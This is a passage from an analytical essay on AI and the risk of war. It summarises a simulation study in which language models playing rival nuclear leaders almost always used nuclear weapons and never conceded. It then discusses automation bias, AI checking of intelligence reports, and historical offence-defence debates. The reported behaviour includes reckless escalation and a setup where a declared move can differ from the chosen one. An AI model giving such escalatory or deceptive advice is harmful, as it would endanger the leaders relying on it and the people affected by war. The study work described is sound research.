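Leaders might also ask AI what to do. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examined how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behaved when they played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two states were fictional, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. One had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had a leader who liked taking risks. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The models chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to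 represent an accident, and told only that model.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened or carried out a strategic nuclear attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a wider tactical nuclear campaign, respectively, and a simulated accident escalated each choice to all-out war.

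The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. When one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied greatly with the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne can't be sure that the deadlines caused the difference, because the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them.

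A simulation in which 95 percent of crises turn nuclear is a poor model of human leaders, because no government has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers since 1945. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". Each game had a winner, and the model was sometimes told that its opportunity might not come again. No real people would die, and no generals, allies or voters could object. People playing the same game might also have used nuclear weapons more freely than real leaders do, but Payne had no human players for comparison. Newer models may behave differently.

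Payne points out that nobody is proposing to let such models decide on nuclear war. The results matter more for governments that use AI as an adviser. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that did compare AI models with people. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. A leader who told such a model that time was running out might get much more aggressive advice than one who did not.

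### Whether wars start by accident

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no war is unintended. Governments choose to fight, though they may not intend the war to be as long or bloody as it becomes, and they don't intend to lose. Lin-Greenberg made a similar case in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Wars Are Not Accidents*. On this view, an AI error might cause an incident, but leaders would still have to decide to turn it into a war.

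Some dangerous accidents have ended without war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, but nobody died and Pakistan did not fire back. However, the record is too short to rule out a serious risk. Even if accidents had created a 1 percent chance of war between nuclear powers in every year since 1949, there would be a 46 percent chance that no such war would have happened by now.

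A war can also be deliberate and still result from an error. If the Americans had boarded the Chinese ship and China had fired on them, officers and leaders on both sides would have chosen to act, but the first choice would have been based on a chatbot's mistake. Blainey's own theory offers the sceptics little support here, because he thought wars usually begin when rivals disagree about their relative strength, and AI could add to such disagreements without causing any accidents.

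*Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could affect a decision to go to war. It could advise the people who decide, or it could start the fighting itself through automated self-defence. For example, autonomous vehicles from two navies might react to each other underwater, or a system might retaliate automatically for a cyberattack. The wars Blainey studied took place before machines could start fighting on their own. Even if they did, a clash between drones is not yet a war, and leaders could stop it if they learned of it in time, though this would be harder the more damage had already been done.

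When AI only gives advice, Erskine and Miller worry most about automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow a computer's output. They argue that language models worsen this bias because they write as if they had understood and weighed a question, when they only predict likely words that sometimes happen to be true. This understates how reliable the best models have become at many tasks. But greater reliability could make automation bias worse, since an official who has seen 200 correct reports may not check the next one.

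### How AI could improve judgement

Human intelligence work also fails in ways that AI might prevent. In late February 2026 a missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. According to a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the US military had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and some of its computer systems did not share information. A program that searched every database before a strike might have found the note.

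AI could check intelligence reports in a similar way, by comparing each claim with the original evidence. This helps less if the checker makes the same mistakes as the analyst. If an analyst misses 10 percent of errors and an AI checker independently misses 10 percent, only 1 percent get past both. But if the analyst and the checker both rely on the same chatbot, nearly 10 percent might get through. Officials could also require every report to state where AI was used, so they know what to examine before sending anyone to board a ship.

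Kreps hopes that AGI will help with larger judgements too. It could forecast the economic damage from sanctions, a blockade's effects on domestic politics, or the chance that a rival would misread a military exercise. She suggests that governments and companies build separate simulation systems but agree on common ways to test them and present their results. They could do this without giving up control of their systems or revealing how those systems work. Rivals that received similar forecasts would have less to disagree about, even if they still distrusted each other.

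Such forecasts could correct the overconfidence O'Hanlon describes, if leaders were willing to hear that a quick victory was unlikely. But each government would use its own secret information about its weapons, so the forecasts might differ most on the most important questions. Kreps also accepts that AI systems could reinforce leaders' mistakes if governments treated the results as neutral truth. If the wording of a question changes a forecast as much as a deadline seemed to change GPT-5.2's choices, an official who already wanted a war could probably find a wording that produced a forecast favouring war.

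## What earlier military revolutions did to the risk of war

Governments have had to judge untried weapons many times before. Strachan (2026) writes in *War and Technology* that most commentators since the mid-nineteenth century have pictured future wars mainly in terms of new technology. Political scientists have used the same history to ask whether wars are more common when weapons make conquest easy.

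### When conquest is easy

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to take territory or destroy forces compared with protecting them. In 1978 Jervis argued that war becomes more likely as this balance shifts towards the attacker, an idea now called offence-defence theory.

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) lists ten ways easy conquest leads to war. One is that attackers gain more from surprise. If a surprise attack turns a defender's two-to-one superiority into a two-to-one inferiority, this matters little when an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer it, but it decides the war when one and a half times is enough. Van Evera also expects states to seize territory as a buffer, keep more secrets, bargain harder, and support reckless allies because losing them would be too dangerous. He expects the same behaviour when leaders believe conquest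 is easy, even if it isn't.

The formal model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) supports the theory at the extremes. Peace is the only possible outcome when attack is extremely hard, and war is the only possible outcome when attack is extremely easy. Even while peace lasts, easier attack makes states poorer because they have to spend more on weapons to deter each other.

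Van Evera tested the theory on Europe by estimating whom conditions favoured in each period.

| Period | Military conditions favoured | Military and diplomatic conditions together favoured | Leaders thought conditions together favoured | Great-power warfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
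| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither clearly | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

The last two columns match closely. Leaders were wrong mainly between 1890 and 1918, when the amount of war matched their beliefs rather than the real conditions.

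Van Evera made these estimates himself, though, and he knew when the wars had happened. His estimates also combine the effects of weapons and diplomacy. He explains the wars of 1859, 1864, 1866 and 1870 mainly by the neutrality of Britain and other powers, which left France and then Prussia free to attack. Responding to an earlier version of the argument, Fearon (1997) objected in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that counting such diplomacy as part of the balance comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it.

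The pattern is weaker but still visible when diplomacy is excluded. Both periods when military conditions favoured attackers had a lot of war. Of the five periods when they favoured defenders, three had little war, one had a medium amount and one included the First World War.

Van Evera finds a similar pattern in ancient China, where war became more common as mass infantry replaced chariots and armies became able to get past border forts. He cites the fall in the number of independent states, from about 200 in the eighth century BCE to one in the late third, as evidence that conquest had become easier. But states disappeared because others conquered them, so his measure of easy conquest partly counts the wars that easy conquest is supposed to explain.

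### Before and after Napoleon

Fearon's own test, which covers the period from 1648, got the opposite result. He took long wars of attrition as a sign that defence was strong, and short, decisive wars as a sign that attack was strong, rather than trying to classify weapons.

| Period | Wars between great powers | Per year | Median length of wars involving a great power | Average great-power battle deaths in those wars |
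|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1789 | 20 | 0.14 | 4 years | 152,000 |
| 1815–1913 | 4 | 0.04 | Under 10 months | 38,620 |

In the earlier period, armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses because bypassing one exposed their supply lines. In the nineteenth century, larger and more mobile armies won decisive battles, yet the great powers fought each other less than a third as often.

Luck is a poor explanation for the difference. If war had been equally likely in every year of both periods, there would have been about a 1 percent chance that four or fewer of the 24 wars fell in the later one. But many things besides weapons changed between the two periods, including how the great powers managed their disputes.

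Fearon suggests that decisive wars frighten leaders. An eighteenth-century king could fight over a border town without much risk to his throne, but after Napoleon a defeated ruler could lose everything. Suppose two states share a region, and each values a share x of it at √x, so it fears elimination more than it wants total control. If each has an even chance of winning or losing the whole region in a war, fighting is worth 0.5 to each, the same as holding a quarter of the region for certain. If victory, defeat and a stalemate that leaves each with half are equally likely, fighting is worth 0.57, the same as holding 0.32 of the region for certain. The chance of a stalemate makes war less frightening, so the bargaining range shrinks from 0.25–0.75 to 0.32–0.68.

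Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers have ever argued for caution because conquest was easy.

If Fearon is right, strong defences are less reassuring than the sceptics might hope. Ifri's *War and Technology*, a summary of Strachan's article, expects land wars like the one in Ukraine to be long and indecisive, and to favour the defender. Such wars would be closer to those of 1648–1789 than to those of the nineteenth century. Leaders might again think they could fight over a border without risking their rule, if they expected that nobody would use nuclear weapons.

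Louis XIV's reign illustrates how cheaper aggression can encourage war. Armies of the time could live partly off plunder abroad, but at home the treasury had to pay them. Before his 1667 war with Spain, Louis argued that sending his army into Spanish lands would be more convenient than feeding it at his subjects' expense.

### Railways, guns, tanks and nuclear weapons

*War and the Engineers* (Lieber, 2005), the best-known attack on offence-defence theory, examines four technologies. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) explains the usual rule that mobility helps attackers, who have to cross ground, and firepower helps defenders, who have to stop them.

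| Technology | What the rule predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | Easier attack and more war | Prussia quickly defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 |
| Modern rifles, machine guns and artillery | Easier defence and less war | The First World War |
| Tanks | Easier attack and more war | The Second World War |
| Nuclear weapons | Easier defence and less war | The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war against each other, but remained dangerous rivals |

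Three of the four cases seem to fit, but Lieber argues that the technology did not produce these results. According to Coletta's review of *War and the Engineers*, Lieber found that defenders could use greater mobility too, and that states could find ways around firepower. Infantry could take cover from artillery, and nuclear powers could still compete through brinkmanship. In his view, the results depended on whether the balance of power gave a state an opportunity to gain influence. In an earlier article on the same four technologies, *Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber, 2000), he accepted that technology can occasionally favour attack or defence, but concluded that beliefs about this have little effect on the likelihood of war.

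In 1866 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian general staff, wrote a memorandum on a possible war with Austria that explained how railways could make up for Prussia's smaller numbers. He left the decision whether to fight to the politicians, which fits Lieber's view that politics came first. But his advice also gave them reason to think they had a better chance of winning than the size of their army suggested, which could have affected their decision.

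Railways may not even have favoured attackers. Van Evera thinks they helped defenders, who could use their own railways to rush troops to a threatened point and could destroy the track as they retreated. If scholars still disagree about railways, governments may find it hard to tell whether drone swarms will favour attack or defence.

Another weakness of Lieber's method, as Coletta argues, is that it separates equipment from doctrine and organisation, even though the German army spent years between the world wars experimenting and reorganising. A military revolution includes all three, so a study of equipment alone tests only part of the claim that such revolutions cause wars.

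Fearon makes a related point about tanks. Germany learned to use them effectively before its rivals did, which changed the balance of power between them. But when NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had large tank forces, many analysts thought that the defender had the advantage. Germany's victory over France in 1940 is therefore better evidence of first-mover advantage than of how tanks affect the offence-defence balance when both sides use them well.

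The 1930s also show that underestimating a new way of fighting can be dangerous. Van Evera argues that Britain, France and the Soviet Union thought defence was strong, so they felt less need to join forces against Hitler. If governments now believed that AI brought little military advantage, they might similarly fail to prepare for a rival that used it well.

Blagden takes a position between Lieber's and Van Evera's. He argues that the offense-defense balance affects whether a state that already has a reason to fight expects to succeed with acceptable losses, but does not give it that reason. New weapons could therefore make wars more frequent even if, as Lieber's argument suggests, every war has a political motive.

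### What Germany expected in 1914

Machine guns, barbed wire and railways strengthened defenders before the First World War, which should have discouraged attack. But Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly, and Van Evera (1984) attributes the war to this "cult of the offensive". The German chancellor expected a "brief storm". In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing army because reservists would need three or four weeks to arrive and the fighting would be decided before then.

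Van Evera argues that in July 1914 these beliefs led Russia and France to mobilise early. He argues that they also made Britain and France reluctant to restrain Russia, an ally they thought they could not do without.

Lieber's *The New History of World War I* (2007) disputes this explanation. Drawing on newer historical research, he argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe and knew that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He writes that they had no bold plan for a quick victory and that fear of their enemies moving first was not why they attacked. If he is right, 1914 is a poor example of the overconfidence that O'Hanlon warns about.

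German leaders could have had a preventive motive for war even if they expected it to be terrible. Van Evera thinks Germany and Austria provoked the crisis partly because they expected to become weaker compared with their rivals, after an arms race that began in 1912.

The disagreement is unlikely to end soon. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes a century of debate in which no consensus has lasted long. This is a serious problem for offence-defence theory because many of its central ideas draw heavily on the July crisis, as Gavin points out in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*. A theory developed to explain 1914 will fit 1914, so the war is weak evidence that the theory is true in general.

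### Counting wars

Statistical studies can draw on many wars rather than one. In *Offense-Defense Theory*, Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005) modelled how the number of wars and lesser military disputes across the international system related to changes in the offence-defence balance over time. They tested whether shifts in the balance had an important effect and whether offence-defence theory explained conflict better than its rivals did, and their results cast doubt on the theory.

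This supports the sceptics, but the finding depends on how well the study measured the balance. Fearon thinks it is virtually impossible to measure the balance for a whole period by examining its weapons. In the nineteenth century, for example, armies gained both mobility and firepower, and there is no obvious way to add the two together. The same weapon may also help one state attack and another defend, depending on their geography and plans.

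Measurement errors can hide a real effect. Suppose decades when attack is easy average two wars, decades when it is hard average one, and the two kinds are equally common. If researchers misclassify a quarter of each kind, they will find averages of 1.75 and 1.25. The doubled risk will look like a 40 percent increase, which would be hard to detect with so few wars.

Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, suggests that scholars should stop looking for a single offense-defense balance and study separate ones for the world, regions and pairs of states. This makes sense for AI, which could help China find ships near Taiwan without making it easier for Russia to advance in Ukraine. But scholars have fewer wars to test a more specific balance on.

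### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. It had a revolutionary weapon, but it did not attack the Soviet Union, a hostile rival that was trying to catch up.

The United States' early nuclear advantage was smaller than the destruction of Hiroshima suggested. Declassified figures show that it had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A trained team needed about two days to assemble each one, and in 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry them.

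In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. The committee expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40 percent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

Some people wanted to exploit the American atomic monopoly anyway. Leslie Groves, the general who had directed the project to build the bomb, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. In a speech in August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested starting a war to compel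 cooperation for peace. President Truman's administration disowned the speech, and Truman said the United States did not believe in preventive war.

NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, gave practical and moral reasons against a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. It warned that an atomic attack might not force a surrender, that Soviet troops could still overrun much of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

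American officials also overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one less than two months later. In Bas and Coe's model, a state has less reason to attack if it expects its rival to catch up slowly, so this mistake may have helped keep the peace.

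The atomic bomb did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, but none could carry atomic bombs. Western aircraft supplied the city until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. American atomic bombs may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the supply planes or invading Western Europe, though he may not have intended to do either.

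The American nuclear monopoly supports the sceptics' claim that a first-mover advantage can be hard to use, even against a rival without nuclear weapons. The United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union mainly because the American arsenal was small, the Soviet army was large, and American leaders and the public did not want another war. A state that led in military AI today would also have to fear nuclear retaliation from its great-power rivals.

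But in other ways an AI lead could be easier to exploit than the atomic monopoly was. The United States took years to build 50 bombs, whereas a state could copy a new cyber weapon or install swarm software on existing drones within weeks. It could also use AI for sabotage that killed few people, which would raise weaker moral objections than destroying cities. And the United States was a democracy largely satisfied with its position in the world, while a state that wanted to take territory might have used the atomic monopoly very differently.

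### How much history can settle

The historical evidence covers few cases. The atomic monopoly is one case, Lieber studied four technologies, and Van Evera's table covers eight periods. Even in the longer record, Fearon counted just ten wars between great powers from 1815 to 1995, including several that most people would not call world wars, such as the Crimean War.

Great-power wars are so rare that a large increase in their risk could go unnoticed. Suppose a military revolution raised the chance of such a war from 2 to 3 percent a year. The chance of 50 years without one would fall from 36 to 22 percent, so 50 such years would be only weak evidence that the revolution had not raised the risk.

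Political changes also tend to coincide with military ones. The mass armies of the 1790s came with the French Revolution, which gave both France and its enemies new reasons to fight. After 1945, nuclear weapons made conquest much harder, and the United States committed itself to defending Western Europe. Either change could have helped prevent a third world war. Fearon adds that wars between great powers had been getting rarer since 1495, so some causes of the peace after 1945 may long predate nuclear weapons.
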